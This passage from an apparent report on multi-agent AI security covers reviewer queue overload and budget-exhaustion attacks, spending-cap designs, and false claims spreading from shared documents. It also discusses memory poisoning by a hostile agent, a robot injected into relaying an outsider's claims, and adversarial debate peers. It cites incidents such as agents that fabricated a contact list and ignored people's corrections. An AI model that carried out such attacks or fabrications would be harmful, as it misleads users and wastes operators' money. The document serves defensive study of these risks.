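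The delay rises so sharply because the reviewer needs spare time to clear a backlog. At six requests per minute, it is free 40 per cent of the time and soon catches up. At 9.5, it is free only 5 per cent of the time, so each backlog lasts much longer and the next one often starts before the last has cleared. At ten or more, the queue has no stable average and tends to keep growing.

Slowing the reviewer down has the same effect as sending it more requests. With six arrivals per minute, a drop in the service rate from ten to 6.5 requests per minute also raises the average time to two minutes. Padding could slow the reviewer by giving it more to read. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attack also slowed an honest job on the same computer by 35 to 66 per cent. If a similar attack halved the reviewer's service rate to five requests per minute while six still arrived, the queue would grow by about one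 request per minute until the attack ended.

Timeouts can lengthen the queue. Suppose agents resend a request after waiting one minute, but the original stays in the queue. Under the same model, about 2 per cent of requests take longer than a minute when six arrive per minute, but 61 per cent do when 9.5 arrive. At the higher rate, the retries push arrivals well above ten per minute and can keep the queue growing even if the attacker stops.

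The formula assumes a single server that takes requests in order, independent arrivals, and service times that follow a particular random distribution. Agents often send several requests at once when they delegate, and these bursts usually lengthen waits. But a group of five agents that each wait for an answer before sending anything else can have at most five requests in the queue. The formula fits a reviewer with many clients much better than the shop's own small group.

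Sometimes the shared reviewer is a person. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a workflow with five agents can turn one operation into five approval requests, and that people who receive too many start approving them without reading. An attacker could hide a dangerous request among the others during a busy period. Like the rest of their catalogue, this attack is hypothetical, but it would not depend on a weakness in any model.

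## Budgets and limits that contain runaway work

A limit can contain an attack that nobody has recognised, such as the long tool exchanges in *Beyond Max Tokens*. But each limit caps only one quantity, and an attacker can usually add work that it doesn't cover.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply | The length of one reply | The number of replies, and everything the model reads |
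| Steps per agent | How often one agent acts | The cost of each step, and the number of agents |
| Delegation depth | The length of a chain of delegations | How many agents each agent delegates to |
| Total spend per request | The bill for one job | The number of jobs |
| Concurrent tasks per requester | How much one requester can run at once | How long each task runs, and how much work it creates inside the group |

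A depth limit of three levels below the first agent allows 85 calls if each agent has four helpers, but 8,421 if each has 20. A limit of 20 steps per agent still allows 1,700 steps in a group of 85. Khan (2026) warns in *Token Budgets* that even the usual output limit on a single reply doesn't cap hidden reasoning, which providers bill for.

### Why a step limit doesn't cap the bill

Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. Most describe ordinary faults, such as retry loops. The largest loss was about $2,150 for one user, and Khan found no case where a fix arrived before somebody paid for the overrun. Because Khan searched specifically for overruns, the reports show that they recur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

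Khan then recreated one of the retry loops with a spending cap of two cents and ran it 30 times under each of several controls. Three of these were step limits that Khan set in popular frameworks: 20 steps in LangGraph, five iterations in CrewAI and four turns in AutoGen. Spending passed the cap in every run. In a second test with a cap of about half a cent, spending under step limits reached nearly 14 times the cap with the most verbose provider.

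Two controls that tracked spending also failed every time, because they added up the cost only after each call had returned, too late to stop the call that broke the cap. Khan's own program never exceeded its cap, because it reserves the most a call could cost before sending it and refuses the call if that amount doesn't fit in the remaining budget. The 30 runs were almost identical, since Khan had turned off the model's randomness, but the program also stayed within its cap in 160 runs with varying randomness.

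### Ceilings and balances

A spending ceiling applies separately to each agent that holds it, while a shared balance goes down when any agent spends. Suppose the online shop's planner has a $10 ceiling and copies it to five subagents. Together, the five can spend $50 without any of them exceeding the ceiling. If each of them copies it to five more, the 30 subagents can spend $300.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes an identity system for agents in which a signed token passes from agent to agent, carrying a spending limit and a maximum delegation depth. Each agent can tighten these limits for the next agent but can't loosen them. The system rejected all 600 attempted attacks in a test, some of which tried to exceed the permitted depth.

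A token works well for carrying a depth limit because depth concerns only the chain that the token travels along, but spending adds up across chains. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that *AIP* sets a ceiling on spending and leaves the running total to other software. Two agents with equally narrow permissions could both spend the last dollar of a shared budget.

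To enforce a total spending limit, a system must either have its agents draw on one account or divide the money between them. Khan tested both methods with three agents working at the same time. Each call cost 23 units, but the software had to allow for 31 because it couldn't know the exact cost in advance.

| Arrangement | Budget | Agents served | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
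| One account, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Divided equally | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided equally | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, all three agents checked the account before any had recorded a cost, so each saw 60 units and went ahead. Khan's collection has 11 entries with this kind of fault. The lock prevented the fault by letting only one agent at a time check the account and reserve money. Two agents were then refused, although one of them could have gone ahead after the first had paid, when 37 units remained. Equal division gave each agent 20 units, less than the 31 it needed, so none of them could work.

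Dividing a budget among agents has the advantage that software can check the division in advance. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires each agent's own usage plus the budgets it hands out to fit within the budget it received. If each helper and the agents below it together stay within the helper's budget, the agent above stays within its own, and the same reasoning applies at every level up to the top of the tree. Retries count against the same budget, so an attacker can't renew it by causing a failure.

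### Keeping the total right when messages go missing

Agents can overspend even when their individual budgets add up to no more than the total allowed. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a coordinator may make two paid calls and gives one each to workers A and B. B makes its call. A sends its call too, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and used no calls, so it reassigns A's call to B, which uses it. Then A's original call goes through. The group has now made three calls, although each decision looked correct at the time.

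Zhu and Wang prevent this by tracking every unit of budget through six states: available, in transit between agents, reserved for a call, quarantined, spent, or forfeited. Quarantined money belongs to a call that may or may not have happened. The six amounts must always add up to the budget issued. They also require each real charge to match exactly one entry in the records, because the amounts can add up even when a charge goes unrecorded.

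In the shop, the money would move like this:

1. The planner starts with $10 available.
2. It delegates $4 to the researcher. The money leaves the planner's balance at once, and neither agent can spend it until the researcher's side accepts the transfer.
3. The researcher wants to call the exchange-rate feed, which can charge at most $1. The software reserves $1 and records exactly which call it is for.
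4. Before sending the call, the software moves the $1 into quarantine and signs a permit. A gateway, through which all paid calls must pass, checks the permit.
5. The feed charges 30 cents. The gateway issues a signed receipt, the software records 30 cents as spent, and 70 cents return to the researcher.

If no reply comes, the dollar stays in quarantine. A timeout can't release it, because the researcher can't distinguish a call that never ran from one whose reply is late. The software can query the gateway for the call's status. If the gateway never accepted the call, it can permanently block the call and certify that it didn't run, which makes the dollar available again. If nobody can establish what happened, the dollar stays in quarantine or the operator writes it off.

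Repeated messages are easier to handle because each transfer and call has a fixed identifier. A second copy gets the original answer and moves no budget, and the software rejects a message that reuses an identifier with different contents. The software also guards against double counting when branches meet. A reviewer that receives work from both the coder and the researcher can't add up the balances they report, since both might refer to the same budget.

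The budget system also has to work when agents lose contact with each other. Suppose $1 remains unassigned and the coder's branch is cut off from the researcher's. Neither branch can tell whether the other has received a request. If each approves a $1 request because it may be the only one, together they spend $2. To prevent this, someone must assign the dollar to one branch beforehand, or the branches must sometimes refuse work that the budget could cover.

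Zhu and Wang prove that no retry, crash, transfer or merger creates extra budget, and that the software settles each charge at most once. They also prove that actual charges, plus the maximum cost of any uncertain calls, never exceed the amount issued. Their proofs allow for malicious agents, but not for a malicious gateway or malicious record-keeping software. Agents must be able to reach paid services only through the gateway, which must be able to enforce a maximum price for each call. This excludes services that reveal their price only after the call.

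Their tests used no language models or paid services. A program explored every reachable state of small versions of the design, up to 16,592 states, and found no violations. The researchers also built a prototype with two processes and killed a process nine times across ten test cases, again without a violation. When they deliberately restored the refund after a timeout, the checks caught it. The prototype didn't include transfers between separate stores or merging branches, which they checked only through the state search. The tests also can't show how much money would be frozen during real work.

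### Burning the budget on purpose

A budget limit gives an attacker a new target. If the shop serves all its customers from a shared budget of $100 a day, anyone who can make its agents waste $100 can shut it down until the next day. Without the limit, the shop would have a larger bill but stay open. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that conserving a budget is no defence against someone who sets out to exhaust it. A compromised agent can spend its share on useless work or withhold its results.

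Their treatment of lost replies may even make such an attack cheaper. If the exchange-rate feed stops answering, each call can freeze its maximum price, so four unanswered calls at up to $1 each would freeze the researcher's whole $4, even if the feed charged nothing. Khan's default method also estimates cautiously, reserving four to six times what calls actually cost, so an attacker who froze those reservations would tie up far more money than the calls were worth.

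The usual solution is to give each requester a separate allowance. If the shop's system has 20 customers, each could get $5 a day. An attacker with one account could then waste only $5 a day, without affecting the other 19 customers. But a customer with an $8 job would be turned away even on a day when everyone else used only $1. Zhu and Wang note that fixed shares are safe but leave money unused, and that a system that doesn't know how many workers it will need must reserve enough for the worst case.

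A compromise is to guarantee each customer $3 and put the remaining $40 in a common pool, from which one customer can take at most $5. The $8 job can now run. An attacker needs eight accounts to empty the pool, and even then the honest customers keep their $3. This works only if accounts are hard to get, because an attacker with hundreds of free accounts could claim hundreds of guaranteed allowances.

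Allowances per requester also work only if the attacker is the one making requests. When a hostile web page causes the extra work, the shop charges it to the honest customer whose job led an agent to the page. A separate allowance for each task protects that customer's other jobs. But if every customer's job reads the same page, each can use its full allowance. Only a limit on the shop's total spending then caps the bill, and reaching that limit stops work for all customers.

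Reservations also leave some money unused. In a test on a working agent framework, Khan gave 40 tasks a shared budget of five cents. The software spent 4.04 cents serving 22 tasks and refused the other 18 because their cautious cost estimates didn't fit within the remaining budget. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer brings the estimate close to the real cost, but it adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

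### Agents that legitimately run for hours

A good limit depends on the job's normal usage, which can vary a lot. Given the range of coding sessions in *HiveMind*, a cap of 500,000 tokens lets an attacker use ten times the tokens a small job needs, while a cap of 100,000 stops many legitimate jobs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 steps as a typical hard cap, which an agent working for hours could easily exceed. Framework defaults can also be too low. Khan records a multi-agent example in Pydantic AI's own documentation that fails because it exceeds the framework's default token limit.

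An alternative is to stop agents that are no longer making progress. The simplest way to detect them is to look for repeated actions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes software that compares each tool call with the last 20 and catches a stuck loop within three repetitions. The developers added this check because iteration limits were too coarse. It catches an agent that keeps trying to open a missing file, but a hostile server could evade it by requesting something slightly different each time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests also checking whether files have stopped changing or edits keep getting smaller. These checks suit the shop's coder better than its researcher, because the researcher may read for an hour before writing anything.

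Other methods try to predict whether a run will fail. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped an agent when its model estimated that it couldn't finish within the budget. This saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It saved almost nothing on short search tasks, which usually ended before the model detected a problem. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicted failure from the model's internal activity after the first round of work. When set to keep 90 per cent of successful runs, this method saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computing as the best single check. It needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

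*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoided that requirement by training small models to monitor an agent using its last three actions and their results. The monitor checks a run at the fifth step and every three steps after that, and stops it if the predicted chance of failure is too high. The researchers tested this by replaying completed runs on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the costlier SWE-bench Pro. The table compares using the monitor with letting every run finish, and the costs shown include the monitoring.

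| Tasks and agent | Cost per solved task | Successful runs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% |

The 24 per cent saving is less attractive than it looks because the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. Total spending fell by about 45 per cent, but the number of solved tasks also fell by 28 per cent. An operator who needs those tasks done would have to pay to run them again. Liang and colleagues had used a different set of tasks to choose a threshold that would stop at most 5 per cent of successful runs, but that limit didn't hold on these tasks. On the Verified tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor was much less likely to stop successful runs, but it caught only six of 119 failing runs.

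Using a large general-purpose model as the monitor cost more than it saved on the Verified tasks. Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling failing runs from successful ones, and it stopped about a third of the failing runs. But its checks cost $127, compared with 44 cents for the small monitor, and raised the cost per solved task by 35 per cent.

So monitoring can save more money than a fixed cap when runs fail without an attacker's involvement, at least on some programming tasks, but it isn't a substitute for a cap against an attacker. Liang and colleagues count an expensive run that eventually passes as a success, and their monitor learns to let such runs continue. The hostile server in *Beyond Max Tokens* produces this kind of run, since it returns the right answer after a long detour. An attacker who prefers to stop work could instead feed an agent a few error messages that suggest failure,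 so that the monitor ends a run that was going well.

For long jobs, it seems best to combine a cheap monitor with a fixed spending cap and pay out the money in instalments. The shop could give the coder $5 at a time, up to $40 in total, and release each instalment only after the code passes another test. A stalled job would then usually lose one instalment instead of the whole budget. The agent must not be able to rewrite the tests, and someone has to decide what happens when the money runs out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving the agent's state and handing the job to a person or an orchestrator, so that hours of work aren't lost when the job reaches the cap. An attacker who can trigger that handover at will, though, could use up the person's time instead.

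## False information that reaches every agent from a shared source

An attack can also cause a group to reach the wrong answer while still finishing on time and within budget. One way is to corrupt something that every agent reads, such as the notebook used by the online shop's coder and both reviewers.

### Why a vote needs separate mistakes

Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five are right in 32.77 per cent of cases, exactly four in 40.96 per cent and exactly three in 20.48 per cent. The majority is therefore right 94.2 per cent of the time.

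Suppose all five agents read the same document, and it misleads all of them in 30 per cent of cases. The vote fails in those cases and is right 94.2 per cent of the time in the others, so its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 94.2, or about 66 per cent. Every agent still reports sincerely, so a voting rule designed to tolerate a few malicious members doesn't help.

Adding agents hardly helps either. With 11 agents, the majority is right 98.8 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 69 per cent of the time with the misleading document, and adding more agents cannot raise that second figure above 70 per cent.

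The document also makes a unanimous vote more likely to be wrong than right. With it, all five agents are right together in about 23 per cent of cases and wrong together in about 30 per cent. Without it, a unanimous vote is almost never wrong.

The shop's two-approval rule has the same weakness. If each reviewer independently misses a flaw 20 per cent of the time, both miss it 4 per cent of the time. But if the notebook wrongly lists the code as sound in 30 per cent of cases and both reviewers believe it, flawed code gets through about 33 per cent of the time.

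### How one claim spreads through a group

A false claim can also enter through one agent and reach the others in messages. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this for a single claim. In the model, an agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts it or depends on it, but not if the output mentions the claim only to reject it. For example, if the coder builds on a library that the notebook wrongly calls safe, it has adopted the claim even if it never repeats it.

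The model gives each agent a probability of having adopted the claim. The average of these probabilities is the expected share of the group that holds it. The group reaches false consensus when this share passes a threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds, so confusion that the agents soon correct does not count. The user chooses the threshold and the number of rounds.

Each agent's probability changes from one round to the next as follows:

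new probability = (1 − δ) × old probability + (1 − old probability) × f

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim, and f is the chance that it picks the claim up from at least one of the agents it reads. Each agent that holds the claim tries once per round to pass it on, and succeeds with probability β. If β is 0.4, f is 40 per cent for an agent that reads one holder of the claim, and 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent, for an agent that reads three. This calculation counts the three attempts as independent even if all three holders got the claim from the same web page.

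The model predicts that the claim will spread while few agents hold it if β × ρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly a network's links amplify what circulates in it. For five agents, ρ is 4 in a full mesh, 2 in a star with two-way links and 0 in a one-way chain.

This condition works poorly for chains. Because ρ is zero in a chain, the condition predicts that a claim will fade whenever agents have any chance of dropping it. But when Xie and colleagues tested a one-way chain, 92 per cent of the agents ended up with the planted item. A claim can pass down a chain once without circulating. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic and don't offer it as a calibrated prediction.

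The full model matched their observations closely, but the test was easy to pass. They ran groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials per topology, and tracked a meaningless codeword instead of a false claim. They chose β and δ to fit each curve, and two adjustable numbers can fit a short curve even if the mechanism is wrong. They also gave every agent the same starting probability, so the fit didn't test the model's predictions about how it matters where a claim enters.

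### Where the claim enters and how it is worded

To see whether ordinary teams correct an error, Xie and colleagues wrote an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions. They tested six frameworks, with three or four agents per team. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the notice, and in the sixth, an average of 89 per cent did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the notice from spreading.

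In both star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, a claim that started with the central agent infected 100 per cent of the system, while one that started with a worker infected only 15.9 per cent in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph. If these are shares of a four-agent team, one worker makes up 25 per cent, so even the worker that received the claim often didn't adopt it, perhaps because the central agent didn't always call on that worker.

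Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder because later work already depends on the error. They support this by showing that delaying a correction from the second step to the sixth raised the number of contaminated rounds before it from 1.0 to 3.9. Some increase is almost inevitable when a correction comes later, so the result indicates how much work might need redoing but not whether the agents would resist the correction.

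In the attack experiments, the attacker inserted one message at the start of each run and couldn't alter any agent's standing instructions. A false claim stated on its own rarely ended up in the final result, except with MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did in 46.7 per cent of runs. The attack succeeded far more often when the message presented the claim as company policy or as a security warning. The table gives the range across three sets of tasks, with 60 runs for each.

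| Framework | Topology | Framed as policy | Framed as a security warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 85.0–96.7% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 98.3–100% | 76.7–96.7% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 95.0–100% | 98.3–100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 98.3–100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 31.7–51.7% | 33.3–46.7% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 98.3–100% |

The framed messages gave the agents false information and also told them how to act, so the attack was partly misinformation and partly injection. The two frameworks with a star topology had very different results, so topology alone doesn't determine how well a group resists. The rates measure how often the error reached the final result. They don't show how often a group met the definition of false consensus, because one agent can spoil a result that the others would have questioned.

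### Checking claims before they travel

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims, and compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones. A claim that follows from the record passes, and one that contradicts it goes back to the sender for rewriting. The defence limits the number of rewrites because two components could otherwise return a message to each other forever.

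The three versions of the defence differ in how they treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. "Speed" passes them on with a warning tag, "Balanced" verifies those from influential agents, and "Strict" verifies all of them. The table compares these versions with three other defences by the share of runs that gave a usable result without the false claim. The figures for framed attacks are averages of the published rates for three frameworks.

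| Defence | All attacks | Framed attacks only | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 88% | 84% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 91% | 89% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 93% | 91% | 57,610 |
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 6% | 12,749 |
| AGrail, a safety check on whole messages | 11% | 1% | 19,902 |
| Control of which agent may act next | 16% | 2% | 13,323 |

Self-review looks much better in the first column because that column includes bare claims, which seldom work anyway. AGrail and the routing control kept the claim out of most final results, but usually by leaving no usable result. Under policy-framed attacks on LangGraph, Speed kept only 58.3 per cent of runs clean.

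Detecting a false claim helps little if the software still delivers it. When Xie and colleagues turned off blocking and rewriting in the Strict version, only 3.1 per cent of runs stayed clean, close to the 2.2 per cent with no defence. The runs without blocking used 34,991 tokens on average, nearly five times as many as undefended runs.

The defence slowed the spread but didn't bring it below the model's threshold. In LangGraph, Speed cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of agents holding the claim from 80 to 18 per cent. Since the fitted δ was zero, the claim should keep spreading slowly in a longer run. The verification step also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built. The shop would need a comparable reference on software libraries, and an attacker might try to corrupt that reference instead.

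### When a robot restates an outsider's claim

A claim can gain trust just because a member of the group repeats it. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) with teams of robots that use language models to plan. The robots' five tasks included patrolling a warehouse and protecting privacy in a hospital. In one version of the attack, an outsider can talk to one robot but can't contact the others or control any robot directly.

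An outsider first gets one robot to restate an unsupported claim as a routine team update, for example about progress or a completed inspection. The other robots receive the update from their teammate and may act on it, perhaps by leaving their assigned zone. The outsider then sends further prompts to the first robot. The prompt injection targets this robot, and the others mostly receive false information from it.

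When robots messaged each other directly and their prompts included safety instructions, the first robot endorsed the claim and at least one other adopted it in 92.9 per cent of cases. Without safety instructions, the rate was 96.7 per cent. With safety instructions, robots adopted the claim in 57.5 per cent of the individual messages that carried one, compared with 88.4 per cent without them. After a successful start, the follow-up prompts always had some effect, though Huang and colleagues count both relaying the claim and unsafe actions as effects.

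These rates can't be compared fairly with those for the other two architectures because the tasks were different. But the other two both ran the same patrol with six ground robots and three drones. In the first, a central planner proposes a plan, and the robots then discuss it among themselves. In the second, the robots report to the planner, which revises their assignments. The table gives the average number of violations, out of nine possible, that the outsider triggered despite safety instructions.

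| Model | Robots discuss the plan | Robots report to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.8 | 0.6 |

A central planner can therefore filter out claims that enter at the edge of a group. This fits the results in *From Spark to Fire*, where claims spread little when they started with workers but further when they started with the central agent.

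The study also tested an attacker who controls one robot. With GPT-4o and robots that discussed the plan, this attacker triggered none of eight possible violations on the patrol, whereas the outsider triggered 6.2 of nine. One possible reason is that the first robot reworded the outsider's claim to suit the task, while the controlled robot sent prepared messages.

The headline results of 97.8 per cent for one architecture and 88.3 per cent for another match individual combinations of model and task rather than averages, and each combination was run only about five times. The claims also did not spread on their own. In the outsider's attacks on robots that messaged each other directly, the attacker's prompts made up roughly half of all interactions.

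### A false lesson from a past success

Some groups of agents keep records of completed tasks and consult them when a similar task comes up. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, show how an attacker can use these records to mislead a group later. The attacker controls an ordinary member of the group, which makes it an insider or an admitted agent. It can't write to the records directly, but it knows which tasks are coming, which one to target and which wrong answer to promote.

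In each test, three agents answered ten questions and then the target question. They discussed each one for two rounds before taking a majority vote. The hostile agent picked up to three earlier questions that resembled the target. It answered them correctly but added a false lesson that applied only to the target question. Because the group got these earlier questions right, the system stored the whole discussion, including the false lesson, as a success.

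When the target question arrived, the system gave every agent the three most similar records. The next table shows how often the group switched to the attacker's answer on questions it got right without an attack. The first figure in each cell is for GPT-5.4 nano and the second for Gemma 4 31B.

| Condition | Reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Medicine (MedMCQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
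| Clean memory, attacker argues for the lesson | 3.6 / 2.4% | 18.1 / 2.1% | 11.9 / 7.6% |
| Poisoned memory, attacker absent | 22.9 / 48.8% | 60.2 / 50.0% | 49.3 / 64.6% |
| Poisoned memory, attacker present | 32.5 / 87.8% | 79.5 / 92.6% | 79.1 / 89.9% |

The same lesson was far more persuasive when agents read it in a record than when a colleague argued for it. Gemma was better than GPT-5.4 nano at rejecting the argument but usually more vulnerable to the record. In one case, an agent calculated the correct price of $4,210.78, then chose $4,738.42 because the record seemed to apply to the question.

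The attack succeeded more often when the attacker was present, partly because the attacker had a vote. One misled honest agent was then enough for a majority, whereas without the attacker it took two. The attacker also persuaded the other agents. Gemma's honest agents gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.61 after reading the poisoned records, and 0.86 after the attacker pointed out that the lesson applied.

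G-Memory, a system that organises past work more selectively, reduced the attack's success rate with GPT-5.4 nano to between 22 and 40 per cent, mainly because it retrieved a poisoned record only about half the time. A separate auditing model that read the discussions afterwards also helped. With the basic memory, 15.7 per cent of attacks succeeded undetected on reasoning questions, compared with 67.2 per cent on medical questions, where false lessons are hard to spot without specialist knowledge. Ahn and Chang ran the auditor only on attacked discussions, so they did not measure how often it raises false alarms.

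The attacker had some advantages that a real one might lack. The memory held at most ten records, so even three randomly chosen questions would have included one of the three most similar to the target 71 per cent of the time. In a memory with thousands of records, a poisoned record would compete with far more others. Each condition was also run only once, on 100 questions. The most important result for defenders is the large difference in effect, seen with both models, between hearing a claim from one agent and reading it in a trusted record.

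### Copies of one model

Agents can share mistakes even if they read different documents. Reid and colleagues call a group of agents a model monoculture if they share a base model, training history or prompt. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, just as identical agents in the Dining Philosophers tests tended to reach for the same fork.

Suppose a model always gets the same 80 per cent of questions right and the rest wrong. Five copies would then agree on every question, and their majority vote would be right 80 per cent of the time, the same as one copy. Real copies fall somewhere between this complete agreement and full independence, since models usually have some randomness in their output.

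If the shop's coder and reviewers run on the same model, the reviewers may miss the same flaws that the coder introduces. Using one model also helps an attacker, who can rent it and privately test which false claims it accepts.

Different models share mistakes too. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models that err at random would match only a third of the time. The 60 per cent figure doesn't measure how often copies of one model fail together, although they would presumably match at least as often. It also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong at once, which matters more for a vote.

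Later agents may not repair an early mistake, even when they have different roles. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Agents may also make the problem worse by changing their answers to match the majority.

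### Labels, separate sources and mixed models

A provenance label records where a claim came from. Reid and colleagues recommend distinguishing agent-generated material from verified material. In the shop, each line in the notebook could have a label showing which page it came from and whether anyone had checked it. The reviewers could then see that three agents citing the same page provide only one piece of evidence.

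Labelling a claim's source is most useful when the source would otherwise be lost, such as when a robot restates what an outsider told it. Huang and colleagues built a gate that tracks a claim's source and checks its evidence before other robots can use the claim. With the gate, 36.6 per cent of the violations that the attacker sought still occurred, down from 70.0 per cent.

A label can also mislead even when it is accurate. The prompts in the memory experiments told agents that each record came from a verified success. The group's answer had been verified, but not every statement in the discussion had. A safer label would attach to each claim instead of the whole record and state exactly what was verified. Software should write the label, because a hostile agent could forge its own.

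Giving agents separate sources can reduce the correlation between their errors. In the earlier example, each of the five agents could read a different document. How much this helps depends on how many documents an attacker can corrupt.

| What the five agents read | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Accurate documents | 94.2% |
| One shared document that misleads in 30% of cases | 65.9% |
| Five documents, one of which misleads in 30% of cases | 90.5% |
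| Five documents, each of which independently misleads in 30% of cases | 61.1% |

An attacker who controls one page can do little when the agents draw on five separate sources. But if every source is as unreliable as the shared one was, the group does slightly worse than before, because at least one or two agents are usually misled. Separate sources therefore help only if corrupting several is harder than corrupting one, which may not be the case if the pages copy each other or one search engine supplies them all.

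Mixing different models helps with blind spots specific to one model, but the same false document can still mislead all of them. Mixing can also bring in weaker models. If three models are right 80, 70 and 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 82.6 per cent of the time even if their mistakes are fully independent, only 2.6 percentage points more often than the best model alone.

An incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files, shows that mixing different models may help little. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025, with no attacker involved, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for it for four days although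 people repeatedly told them there was no list. Labeling the file as just created by Sonnet, with no source, would probably have helped more than adding another model.

The most useful change for the shop is probably to have one reviewer look up the library's known flaws in an independent security database before it reads the notebook. This adds one search per library, and an attacker would then have to corrupt both the database and the web page to get both approvals.

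## Participants who argue a group into a wrong answer

An attacker who can't corrupt what a group reads may be able to join the group and argue for a wrong answer. The attacker's agent can usually vote, but it can do harm only through the messages it sends, which can at most misinform the other members.

### How a wrong answer gains ground in a debate

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers, and then revise their own. After a fixed number of rounds, they vote. Suppose the online shop adds a third reviewer from outside and lets the three settle disputed points this way. They must decide how many decimal places a price in Japanese yen needs. The right answer is none, but the outside reviewer belongs to an attacker who wants the answer to be two.

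1. Each reviewer answers alone. The shop's own reviewers both answer "none", one of them with a short, hesitant explanation. The outsider answers "two" and cites an accounting standard that doesn't exist.
2. Each reviewer receives the other two answers. The hesitant reviewer sees one answer that matches its own and one detailed argument against it, and switches to "two".
3. The reviewers exchange answers again. The remaining reviewer now sees two colleagues who disagree with it. It either switches as well or loses the vote by two to one.

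The hesitant reviewer's switch may do more damage than the outsider's first message, because it creates a majority. The two wrong answers look independent, although one came from the other. The outsider also never switches. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran debates of this kind in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*. Their software reminded the hostile agent after every round to keep its answer, so only the honest agents could change their answers.

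Some systems skip the debate if the agents already agree. In *MediHive*, a system for medical questions, the agents debate only if support for the leading answer falls below a threshold such as 80 per cent. In a group of three, one hostile member could always force a debate, because two out of three is only 67 per cent. In a group of five, four matching answers reach the threshold, so the attacker would also need an honest agent to make a mistake.

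### Conformity and pressure

Conformity is an agent's tendency to adopt the view that most of the group seems to hold. It is often reasonable, but an agent can't easily tell whether the others reached their answers independently. An agent may also agree with the group in its messages without changing its own answer. *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) studied such effects by comparing agents' private answers before and after a discussion.

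Models also abandon right answers when they face no opposing majority. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, testers challenged four systems' answers to 237 exam questions over three rounds. GPT-4o gave up 41 right answers and corrected 18 wrong ones, while Gemini 2.0 Pro gave up 43 and corrected 10. An attacker's agent might therefore lower a group's accuracy just by objecting to every answer.

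An agent that rarely changes its answer can persuade others even if it is often wrong. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three models debate diagnoses from photographs of plants, with no attacker. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3 per cent of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when it changed its verdict, whereas Grok cited Qwen-VL's only ten times. A hostile agent that never changed its verdict would look much like Grok did in these debates, although Grok was not attacking the group.

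### How often right answers turn wrong

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured the damage a hostile agent did in groups of three agents that debated for five rounds. They told the hostile agent to defend a plausible wrong answer without hedging, and gave it the same length limit as the others so it couldn't win by writing more.

The table covers questions that every honest agent answered correctly at first. It gives the share on which at least one honest agent was wrong by the end. In the last column, a different model, gpt-oss-120b, replaces one of the honest agents.

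| Honest agents and questions | No attacker | One attacker | One attacker, one honest agent replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
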